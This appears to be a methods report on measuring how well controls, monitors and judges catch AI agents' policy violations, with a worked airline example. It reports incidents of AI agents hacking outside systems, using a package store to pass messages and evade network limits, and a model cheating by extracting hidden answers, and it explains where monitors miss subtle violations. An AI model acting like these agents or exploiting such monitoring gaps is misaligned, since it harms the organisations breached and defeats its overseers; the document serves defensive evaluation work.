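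| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | A security alert, then evidence shared with Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | A review of past runs |
| Anthropic's models during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | A review of past runs |
| Google's model during hacking tests | May | Not reported | By 24 September | Not reported |

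The Hugging Face dates come from the two companies involved, and the Anthropic dates come from its own report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For Medicare, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The evidence for the Google row is much weaker. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, dates the event to May and gives the number of affected companies as three.

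OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents that were using an internal store of software packages to exchange messages and get around network restrictions. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable, and responders then found that it had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took the store offline and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

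The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face intrusion came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's systems but had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had been less conspicuous, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. An incident record should therefore give separate dates for when the first alert came, when someone recognized a violation, and when everyone affected had been identified.

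Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own by reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

In one of these incidents, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public package registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of its model's role only through its later review. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, so an evaluator who relied on victims' reports would have missed these incidents.

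The Medicare case also shows how long each stage can take. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI had documented the access internally by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, whose security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

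These discoveries were not independent. The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic's review, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that it also helped prompt the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare access. Some of the events had happened in spring, but a chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise between July and September, partly because developers had started looking harder.

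Public databases can date and count the same events differently. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, lists Anthropic's breaches under 1 September. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three affected organizations in one entry. The same events could also be counted as three incidents or six runs.

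### Waiting long enough

The absence of an incident report means little soon after an action. If OpenAI had scored its June runs on 30 June using only reports of harm, it would have counted the Medicare run as legitimate, and that verdict would have been wrong by 12 August.

An organization that compares a control's performance in two different months should allow the same follow-up time for both. Otherwise, the more recent month will tend to look better because people have had less time to discover its violations. The organization should also update the labels when new evidence appears, and keep the old ones so that it can explain why a published rate changed.

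If the organization can't wait, it can make a rough correction using past delays. Let F(t) be the share of eventually discovered violations that people discover within t days. Then

expected eventual count = count after t days / F(t)

If half of past discoveries took no more than 60 days, then F(60) = 0.5, and six known violations after 60 days would suggest that about 12 will eventually be discovered. But F(t) is based only on discovered violations, so the correction can't account for those that are never discovered. Past delays also predict future ones poorly when an organization changes how it searches, as both developers did after the Hugging Face attack.

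### A blocked action leaves no outcome

Suppose two of the five missed violations in the airline's table of 1,000 attempted cancellations later lead to recorded losses. The airline would know that its control had missed at least two violations, but it couldn't calculate the miss rate, because the 15 violations the control stopped caused no loss to record.

Later outcomes can't establish the false-block rate either. The control wrongly stopped 49 legitimate cancellations, but because they never took place, later loss records can't show whether they would have been harmless. Some of the refused customers may complain, but customers whose requests broke the rules may complain too, so complaints alone can't show which refusals were wrong.

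*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines cases where a decision determines which outcomes can be observed, with bail as the main example. If a judge releases a defendant, the court can learn whether the defendant fails to appear or commits another crime. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. An algorithm trained or tested only on released defendants may therefore perform differently on those judges detained.

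One of their methods uses differences in leniency among judges. If the court assigns comparable cases to all judges, lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, which provides outcomes for those cases. An organization could make a similar comparison by randomly assigning approval requests to employees who differ in strictness. It would still have no outcomes for requests that even the most lenient employee refused.

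A reviewer can often judge a blocked action without an outcome by comparing the agent's proposed action in the log with the policy. The missing outcome matters most for claims about harm. An airline can reasonably say that its control stopped 15 policy violations if reviewers have confirmed them, but it needs more evidence to say that the control prevented 15 losses.

A fall in incidents after the airline introduces a control also doesn't show that the control worked. The agent may have received fewer difficult requests, or employees may have become worse at noticing violations.

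### Replaying the same action under different controls

One way to recover the missing outcome is to repeat the action in a copy of the system, with and without the control. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, did this for agents that act on information that may have changed since they read it. (This is a different team from the one that tested ActPlane.)

Suppose an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to publish it for use. Before the agent acts, somebody may add a note for auditors, which doesn't affect whether publication is safe. Alternatively, a new validation may fail, which makes publication unsafe. The researchers created matching pairs of harmless and harmful changes for 16 kinds of operation, then tested several controls on them in a real database. Each control below faced 1,600 harmless changes:

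| When the control blocks an action | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% |
| The conditions that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three controls allowed an unsafe write in these tests. With no control, 45.5% of the decisions produced one. A company that looked only at incidents would have found all three controls equally good, although two of them blocked most or all of the actions that would have remained safe.

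The researchers also replayed 3,456 proposals that language models had written. This exposed a fault in another variant of the second control, which compared the record's current version number with the number in the agent's proposal. Models sometimes supplied the wrong number, and if a harmful change then brought the record to that number, the control let the action through. Of all replayed decisions, 4.9% led to unsafe writes. The tests with scripted proposals could not have revealed this fault because those proposals always contained the number that the agent had been shown.

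Replay still depends on a correct definition of harm and a faithful copy of the system. The third control in the table checked only the conditions the researchers had declared, and all five hazards they added outside those conditions got past it. To replay an agent's action, an airline would need to restore the booking, fare rules and customer's authentication as they were when the agent acted, and prevent the copy from issuing real refunds or sending real emails.

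Replaying one action also doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to a block, which limits the conclusions from a test that OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI applied auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, to records of the agents' runs. In preliminary results, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Because OpenAI chose runs already known to be involved in the attack, the test provides little information about how often auto-review interrupts legitimate work. It also cannot establish that the attack would have failed, since the agents had been persistent and might have looked for another route.

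New runs can capture that reaction. OpenAI also reran agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is better evidence about changes in behaviour, but it doesn't measure the effect of auto-review alone, and the result may be specific to this test.

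### Letting some actions proceed

If an organization can't build a realistic copy, it can let every action proceed and log the control's decisions without enforcing them, as Im did in one arrangement. It can then see what happened after each action that the control would have blocked.

Letting flagged actions proceed also lets violations happen. If the airline did this with the 64 cancellations its control had flagged, it would serve 49 customers correctly but allow 15 forbidden cancellations. It would still need an adjudicator to decide which cancellations the policy allowed. And because the control never blocks anything during the trial, the airline couldn't learn how the agent would respond to a refusal.

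Random enforcement reduces the number of violations allowed. The airline could enforce most of the control's blocks but release each flagged cancellation with probability 1/4. It would then release about 16 of the 64. If reviewers found that 12 of those 16 were legitimate, the estimated number of legitimate cancellations among all those flagged would be

12 / (1/4) = 48

This is close to the true number, 49, but the sample is small. With 12 legitimate cases out of 16, the share of similar flagged cancellations that were legitimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

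The airline should make the random choice only once for each request, so that an agent can't get another chance of release by retrying. If the airline randomly chose whether to enforce the control for a whole run, it could also compare the agent's behavior after a block with its behavior when the action went ahead.

The organization should limit such a trial to actions that it can reverse in practice. The airline might hold a cancelled seat and delay the refund for a day to leave time to restore the booking. It should test the reversal before the trial begins and tell the customer if the cancellation is only provisional. Some actions are unsuitable because the harm can't be undone. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the company could replace stolen credentials, but that would not retrieve data the agents had already copied.

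The restriction also limits how far the result applies, because a control that makes good decisions about reversible cancellations may make poor ones about publishing private files. For irreversible actions, an organization has to rely on replay, planted cases or review of blocked requests.

### What does overlap between two sources prove?

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitored its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour. According to IT Brief UK, the system had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and others that they had not reported.

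The overlap with employees' reports sounds like evidence that the monitor misses very little. A method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, makes the necessary assumptions explicit. If one source finds n₁ violations, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total N is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose a monitor finds 40 confirmed violations and employees find 25, with 20 in common. The monitor found 20 of the employees' 25 cases, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all violations, the total is 50. Together, the two sources found 45 different cases, leaving about five that neither found.

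The calculation assumes that a violation which employees notice is no more likely than any other to trigger the monitor. That is often implausible, because an agent that deletes a directory and announces it will attract everyone's attention. Consider 100 violations, of which 25 are conspicuous. Employees report all 25 conspicuous ones and none of the others. The monitor finds 20 of the conspicuous violations and 20 of the other 75:

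| | Conspicuous | Inconspicuous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Found by the monitor | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by employees | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Found by both | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The counts in the last column are the same as before, so the formula again gives 50. But the true total is 100, so the monitor found 40% of the violations rather than the estimated 80%.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If employees don't report cases they know the monitor has flagged, m will be too small. m is also too small when two records describe one incident differently and nobody recognises the match. Separately, false alarms inflate n₁ unless reviewers remove them first.

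At OpenAI, the monitor flagged every case that employees reported, so m equals n₂ and the formula reduces to N = n₁. That would mean the monitor missed nothing, but employees probably report behaviour that is easy to notice, so the result is weak evidence about subtle violations. The 1,000 alerts can't serve as n₁, because not all of them are confirmed violations and many came from staged tests.

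The number of employee reports also matters. With only 10, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all of them. With 100 independent reports, that chance would be negligible. Even then, the evidence would apply only to the kinds of behaviour that employees notice and report.

A random sample of unflagged runs would avoid this bias towards conspicuous cases, provided that the reviewers could recognise subtle ones. But when violations are rare, reviewers would have to check many runs to estimate how often they occur. If they checked 1,000 unflagged runs and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 30,000 violations among 10 million runs.

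OpenAI's staged tests could check more directly what the monitor misses, because they can serve as planted cases. To learn about subtle violations, the testers would have to provoke some that an employee would be unlikely to notice.

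## How should disagreement between adjudicators be measured and resolved?

Suppose two reviewers read the record of the same cancelled booking, and one labels it a violation while the other labels it legitimate. The airline needs a single reference label to score its control, but it should find out why the reviewers disagreed before choosing one, because a vote can correct an oversight but can't supply a missing log or clarify an unclear policy.

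### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reviewer overlooks the booking date in a long log | Point to the evidence and let the reviewer correct the label |
| Different evidence | One reviewer has the full log and the other has a shortened copy | Give both the full log and have them label the run again |
| Different readings of the rule | One reviewer counts a mistake that the agent later corrected, and the other doesn't | Ask the policy's owner which reading is right, write it down and relabel every affected run |
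| A case the rule doesn't decide | The policy allows refunds after a "significant" delay without defining one, and the flight left 90 minutes late | Label the run undecided, ask the owner to extend the policy for future runs, and report results under each possible ruling |

Reviewers' written reasons usually show why they disagree. If they cite different facts, one of them has probably missed something or received a different record. If they cite the same facts but state the rule differently, they have read the policy differently. To tell whether one of them misread the policy or the policy left the case undecided, the airline can ask the policy's owner to point to whatever settles the question. If the owner has to make a new decision, the policy didn't settle the case when the agent acted.

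Im's annotators had to make such a decision about seven runs in which the customer confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent carried it out. The labelling guidelines didn't fully settle whether the agent was wrong to leave the database unchanged. The annotators agreed that the agent was wrong, applied this ruling to all seven runs and wrote down their reasons. The labels are therefore consistent, but a company that ruled the other way would label the same runs differently.

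Some faults cause no disagreement between annotators. Before labelling began, Im found that the software preparing the annotators' records had cut off long tool results, much as the control's verifier had lost the order status. Im fixed the fault and regenerated the records. Without the fix, both annotators would have lacked the same evidence and could easily have agreed on a wrong verdict.

### Why one agreement figure misleads

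Im's annotators agreed in 84.2% of runs on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. In their second attempt at labelling policy compliance, they agreed in 74.2%. These figures are ten points apart, but kappa was 0.686 for request handling and 0.306 for compliance.

Much of the gap comes from how often the annotators gave the same common verdict. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each figure:

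chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

The agreement expected by chance is about 50% for request handling and 63% for compliance. The annotators called about three-quarters of the runs compliant, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. As one verdict becomes more common, there is less room for agreement beyond chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more.

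Only one set of counts fits all the statistics that Im published for the second attempt at compliance:

| | Annotator B: compliant | Annotator B: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: compliant | 76 | 24 |
| Annotator A: violation | 7 | 13 |

These counts make it possible to measure agreement on each verdict separately. For violations, the formula is

agreement on violations = 2 × (both say violation) / (2 × (both say violation) + disagreements)

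When one annotator called a run a violation, the other agreed 46% of the time (26 / 57), compared with 83% for compliant runs. For request handling, agreement was 83% for one verdict and 85% for the other. An organization measuring a miss rate should pay most attention to agreement on violations.

The separate figures also cast doubt on how much the annotators' meeting helped. Raw agreement rose between their two attempts at judging compliance, but agreement on violations fell from at least 59% to 46%. They had decided to stop counting corrected mistakes as violations, which may have removed some of the easier cases.

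Gwet's AC1 is a measure of agreement that is less sensitive than kappa to a common verdict. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of runs that the two annotators called compliant. This estimate falls as one verdict becomes more common. For the compliance labels it is 36%, which gives an AC1 of 0.595, almost twice the kappa from the same verdicts. Im had planned to report both. AC1 helps to show whether a low kappa mainly reflects a common verdict.

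AC1 can make a judge look much more reliable than it is when violations are rare. As Do and colleagues point out, kappa can fall to zero or below in these cases despite high raw agreement, which makes AC1 an attractive alternative. But suppose a judge and its reviewers agree on 196 of 200 runs, while the judge flags three legitimate runs and misses the only violation. AC1 is about 0.98 and kappa about −0.01, but agreement on violations is zero, so an evaluator who reported only AC1 would hide the judge's failure.

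Krippendorff's alpha is useful when more than two reviewers take part, when some of them skip cases, or when they use a scale:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

When reviewers rate cases on a scale, the evaluator can give larger disagreements more weight. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational agents, used alpha for ratings from 1 to 5, so a 4 against a 5 counted as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha was 0.687 for coherence and 0.657 for helpfulness. When two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question about every case, alpha adds little to kappa, and it falls in much the same way when one verdict is much more common than the other.

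No fixed correction converts raw agreement into kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared the two for 21 model-based judges and found an average gap of 38.6 points on one benchmark and 10.4 on another. An evaluator should therefore publish the four counts, as in the table above, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Counts of disagreements are more useful when the evaluator separates them by type of case. In *AdversaBench* (2026), three judges checked whether models had failed adversarial tests. They disagreed on none of the 15 reasoning cases, two of the 15 tool-use cases and five of the 15 instruction-following cases. An overall figure would not have shown where the judges needed clearer criteria.

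Higher agreement between judges can be misleading, even after correction for chance. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), models judged agents' tool calls with and without a reference answer. Without the answer, average agreement rose from 79.1% to 92.6%, and kappa from 0.419 to 0.559. The researchers attribute the increase to instructions that pushed the judges towards similar verdicts rather than to real consensus.

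### From two verdicts to one reference label

An organization can settle disagreements without hiding them by following these steps:

1. Two reviewers label each run independently, without seeing each other's verdicts, the control's decision or a judge's verdict. Each notes the facts and the rule behind the label.
2. The organization saves these original labels and calculates agreement from them.
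3. It identifies the cause of each disagreement, supplies any missing evidence and lets reviewers correct their slips.
4. A third reviewer or a meeting considers what remains, using the record and the written policy.
5. Whoever decides writes down the reason for the final label, or marks the run undecided.
6. The organization calculates its results twice, with and without the disputed cases.

A third reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts is less likely to defer to a colleague, but may have the same difficulty with an unclear rule. A meeting is better at exposing missed evidence and different readings, but a senior or persistent person can dominate it, especially if they designed the control. Asking everyone to reveal their verdicts at the same time, before discussion, reduces this risk.

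The sixth step shows which conclusions depend on how the disputes were settled. Im's write rule matched the human labels on request handling more often than the judge did, by 18.2 percentage points with all 120 runs included and by 18.6 points without the disputed labels. On policy compliance, leaving out the disputed labels changed the order of the adjudicators, which is another reason not to rank them on that question. The result without disputed cases is only a check, because a control may perform worse on those cases.

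Im's procedure allowed the annotators to leave a dispute unresolved, but they settled all 80. Every dispute may have had an answer, or the two annotators may have felt they ought to produce one when they met. Asking the policy's owner to review a few of the settled cases would help show which explanation is right.

### What voting assumes

Majority voting works well when each adjudicator is usually right and their errors are independent. If three adjudicators each have a 10% chance of error on a case, the majority is wrong with probability

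3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Majority voting increases the share of violations missed when each adjudicator already misses most of them. If three lenient judges each miss 60% of violations independently, the majority misses about 65%. The judges could still have excellent overall accuracy, because nearly all actions are legitimate.

An even number of votes also requires a rule for ties. Im counted a split between the judge's two verdicts as a pass. Splits were rare, and counting them as failures instead changed no agreement figure by more than 1.8 percentage points. With a less consistent judge, the tie rule could matter much more, so the organization should choose it before seeing the results.

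A majority vote gives every adjudicator equal weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each rater's errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. For verdicts of "violation" or "legitimate", their method works as follows:

1. Start with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote.
2. Estimate each adjudicator's sensitivity and specificity against those labels, along with the share of cases that are violations.
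3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each case is a violation.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, weighting each case by its probability, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 20% of the sampled runs are violations. It also estimates that adjudicator A has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, while B and C each have 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A calls a run a violation, but B and C clear it. If the run is a violation, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. If it is legitimate, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The probability of a violation is therefore

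(0.2 × 0.441) / (0.2 × 0.441 + 0.8 × 0.0081) = 93%

If adjudicator A reports a violation in a run and adjudicators B and C do not, a majority vote clears the run. A method that estimates each adjudicator's error rates gives A's verdict more weight if A rarely raises false alarms and B and C often miss violations. This method generally needs at least three adjudicators, because the verdicts of two don't contain enough information to estimate the errors of both.

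The method also assumes that, among cases with the same true verdict, one adjudicator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Model-based judges that share errors violate this assumption. In Im's main experiment, a majority vote among the judge, the judge with the policy and the write rule would have cleared all 11 confirmed forbidden writes, because only the write rule flagged them.

The Dawid–Skene method could easily make the same mistake. It finds the pattern of errors that best explains the verdicts, so two judges that nearly always agree look accurate. It would then tend to treat the write rule's correct objections as false alarms. Running the method for longer, or adding another judge with the same weakness, would not help. The organization needs some cases whose answers have been established independently, including the kinds of violation that its judges are likely to miss together.

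### More than one defensible verdict

Both voting and the Dawid–Skene method assume that every case has one correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where this assumption fails. It separates human disagreement into lapses of attention, real differences in interpretation, and the effect of making people choose one answer when they would accept several. For example, two reviewers may both think a 90-minute delay could reasonably count as "significant" or not. If they must choose, one may habitually answer "violation" and the other "legitimate", even though they agree about the case.

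Guerdan and colleagues prove that such forced choices can't show how often people would have accepted both answers, even if nobody makes a mistake. They suggest letting reviewers select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per case with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

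A small number of borderline answers can have a large effect on the results. In a set of ratings of online comments, one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers calculated that if 5% of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments would double.

The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Choosing a judge by its agreement with reviewers who had to pick one answer sometimes produced a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen when reviewers could mark every answer they found acceptable. People and models can resolve borderline cases differently, so a judge may score badly for choosing the other acceptable answer, or score well because it tends to resolve those cases as the reviewers do.

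### How much of the result comes from the adjudicator?

Wargame referees have long ruled on moves that have no correct outcome. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applied their methods to model-based judges. In the exercise, a player proposed an action and stated its chance of success, the adjudicator set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine scripted games with the original die rolls, so only a change in the adjudicator's ruling could change an outcome.

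In some cases a judge adjusted a target taken from the rulebook, and in others the judge set the target. The table shows how many outcomes changed when the same judge ruled again and when a different judge ruled.

| Comparison | Judge adjusted the rulebook's target | Judge set the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

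Replacing the judge changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Starting from a written rule made both judges much more consistent. For an airline, this is another reason to give a judge specific criteria instead of asking whether a run seems acceptable.

Epstein recommends reporting how much of the variance in scores comes from the choice of judge. In this experiment, it was only 1.0% of the variance in the actions' chances of success. Another 5.6% came from the judges responding differently to the two methods, and 59.2% remained unexplained. The judge's share reflects only differences in how generous the judges are on average, so it can be tiny even when they disagree about many individual cases.

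Such disagreements can cancel out in the total. A panel of four judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but 24 became successes and 16 became failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. In a test of a control, two judges might each find 20 violations among the airline's 1,000 attempted cancellations but disagree about which ones. The base rate would be 2% with either judge, but the control's miss rate could differ greatly between them. An evaluator should therefore report the share of individual verdicts that change, as well as the share of variance.

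Disagreement within the panel did little to identify the least dependable rulings, although Epstein had expected it to. For each action, the panel recorded a confidence band, the gap between its most and least generous members. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's in 9.1% of cases with a narrow band and 10.5% of those with a wide one, a correlation of only 0.02. Panel members could say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. An organization that plans to have people review only the cases where its judges seem uncertain should first test whether those cases contain more errors.

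Epstein also recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion. One published finding from the exercise depended on 15 rulings, and it changed every time a judge ruled again. Another depended on 190 and changed in only one repeat, in one of the nine games. The airline's 25% miss rate comes from five missed violations out of 20. If a later review found that two of those five had been legitimate, the rate would fall to 3 out of 18, or 17%.

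These results come from one exercise, and Epstein belongs to the project that created it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it has no correct answers or human verdicts to compare the rulings with. It is useful evidence that individual rulings can change while the totals stay the same, but the percentages may not apply to judges of agents' actions.

### Publishing the result under each ruling

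When reasonable people could score the same behaviour differently, an evaluator can publish the result under each way of scoring it. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, did this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

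| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. Publishing only the 11.3-hour estimate would have hidden how strongly the result depended on the scoring rule.

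The airline could do the same with undecided cancellations. Suppose a test contains the 20 agreed violations plus ten cancellations that the policy doesn't settle, and the control let eight of those ten through. If all ten are legitimate, the control missed 5 of 20 violations, or 25%. If all ten are violations, it missed 13 of 30, or 43%.

The policy's owner might also count some of these cancellations as violations and not others. The miss rate would be lowest, at 23%, if the owner counted only the two that the control stopped, and highest, at 46%, if the owner counted only the eight that it let through. The airline could then say that its control stopped more than half of the violations in the test under any ruling, but to say that the control missed only a quarter of them, it would have to state which ruling it had used.

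## How can error rates be estimated when the adjudicator makes mistakes?

If an organization uses a model-based judge for most of its labels, those labels will include the judge's mistakes. If it knows how often the judge errs, it can try to correct the totals, but this is hard when violations are rare.

Suppose the airline's agents attempt 100,000 actions of all kinds in a month, and 100 of them are violations. The control stops 80 of the violations and also blocks 400 legitimate actions, so its true miss rate is 20%. The airline doesn't know this, so it asks a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity to label every action:

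| | Actions | True violations | Violations flagged | Legitimate actions flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the control | 99,520 | 20 | 18 | 995 | 1,013 |
| Blocked by the control | 480 | 80 | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

If the airline treats every flag as a violation, the control appears to have missed 1,013 of 1,089 violations, or 93%. The judge labels 99% of actions correctly, but its false flags on allowed actions outnumber the real misses by about 50 to one. The estimated false-block rate barely changes, from 0.40% to 0.41%, because legitimate actions are so common that a thousand wrong labels hardly affect their total.

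### Subtracting the judge's expected errors

The judge's flags are a mixture of violations it recognised and legitimate actions it got wrong:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the derivation:

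true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A miss rate requires the number of violations among both allowed and blocked actions, so the airline applies the formula to each group separately. The judge flagged 1.0179% of allowed actions, which gives

(0.010179 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0201%

That is 20 of the 99,520 allowed actions. For the blocked actions, the observed rate is 15.83% and the corrected rate is 16.67%, or 80 of 480. The miss rate is therefore 20 / (20 + 80), which is the correct 20%.

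### Why the correction is fragile

In practice, the airline has to estimate the judge's specificity, and the answer depends heavily on that estimate:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated missed violations | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.50% | 576 | 88% |
| 99.01% | 31 | 28% |
| 99.00% (true value) | 20 | 20% |
| 98.99% | 9 | 10% |
| 98.98% | −2 | Impossible |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimate of the adjudicator's false-positive rate is enough to halve the estimated miss rate. Across nearly 100,000 allowed actions, that error changes the expected number of false flags by about ten, and the control missed only 20 violations.

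No realistic validation sample can measure specificity that precisely. If the airline checked the judge on 1,000 legitimate actions and found ten false flags, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%, which covers almost the whole table. To estimate it to within 0.01 percentage points, the airline would need about 3.8 million labeled legitimate actions.

Medical researchers face the same problem. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowered the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often produces negative rates and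 that its usual intervals treat the test's accuracy as known.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to model-based judges and include the uncertainty from the validation sample. Suppose the judge labels n actions and flags a share p of them. Let q₁ be its sensitivity, measured on m₁ violations, and q₀ its specificity, measured on m₀ legitimate actions. The variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

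[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 legitimate actions and 100 violations in the validation sample, the estimated number of violations among the airline's allowed actions has a standard error of about 354. The airline would have to report 20 missed violations with a margin of error of nearly 700. About 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

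Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of validation labels between the two kinds of case. Their rule implies that the airline should label about 31 legitimate actions for every violation, although testers may prefer to collect violations.

A larger validation sample can only partly reduce the error. Even if the airline knew the specificity exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance from month to month, typically by about 31. The standard error of the corrected number would still be about 36 missed violations, and the corrected number would be negative more than a quarter of the time.

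The correction works much better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 validation cases. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Shared errors make the control look better

So far we have assumed that the judge recognises violations equally well whether the control stopped or missed them. This is unlikely if the judge and the control make the same errors, for instance because they use the same model.

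Suppose the judge still recognises 90% of the stopped violations but only 30% of the missed ones. It now flags six of the 20 missed violations instead of 18, so its flags on allowed actions fall from 1,013 to 1,001. If the airline still assumes 90% sensitivity for both groups, the correction gives 6.5 missed violations and 80 stopped ones. The estimated miss rate is 6.5 / 86.5, or about 7.5%, although the true rate is still 20%.

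Measuring the judge's average sensitivity more carefully would not fix this, because the same denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, applies to both groups and cancels out of the miss rate. Any single value for sensitivity gives 7.5%. The airline needs a separate sensitivity for the violations the control missed. If that sensitivity is 30%, the denominator for the allowed actions is 0.29 and the formula again gives 20 missed violations.

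To measure that 30%, however, the airline needs examples of violations that get past its control. It could collect them from earlier audits, or write planted cases and keep the ones the control lets through. The Dawid–Skene method and capture-recapture can't replace these examples, because shared errors violate the assumptions of both methods too.

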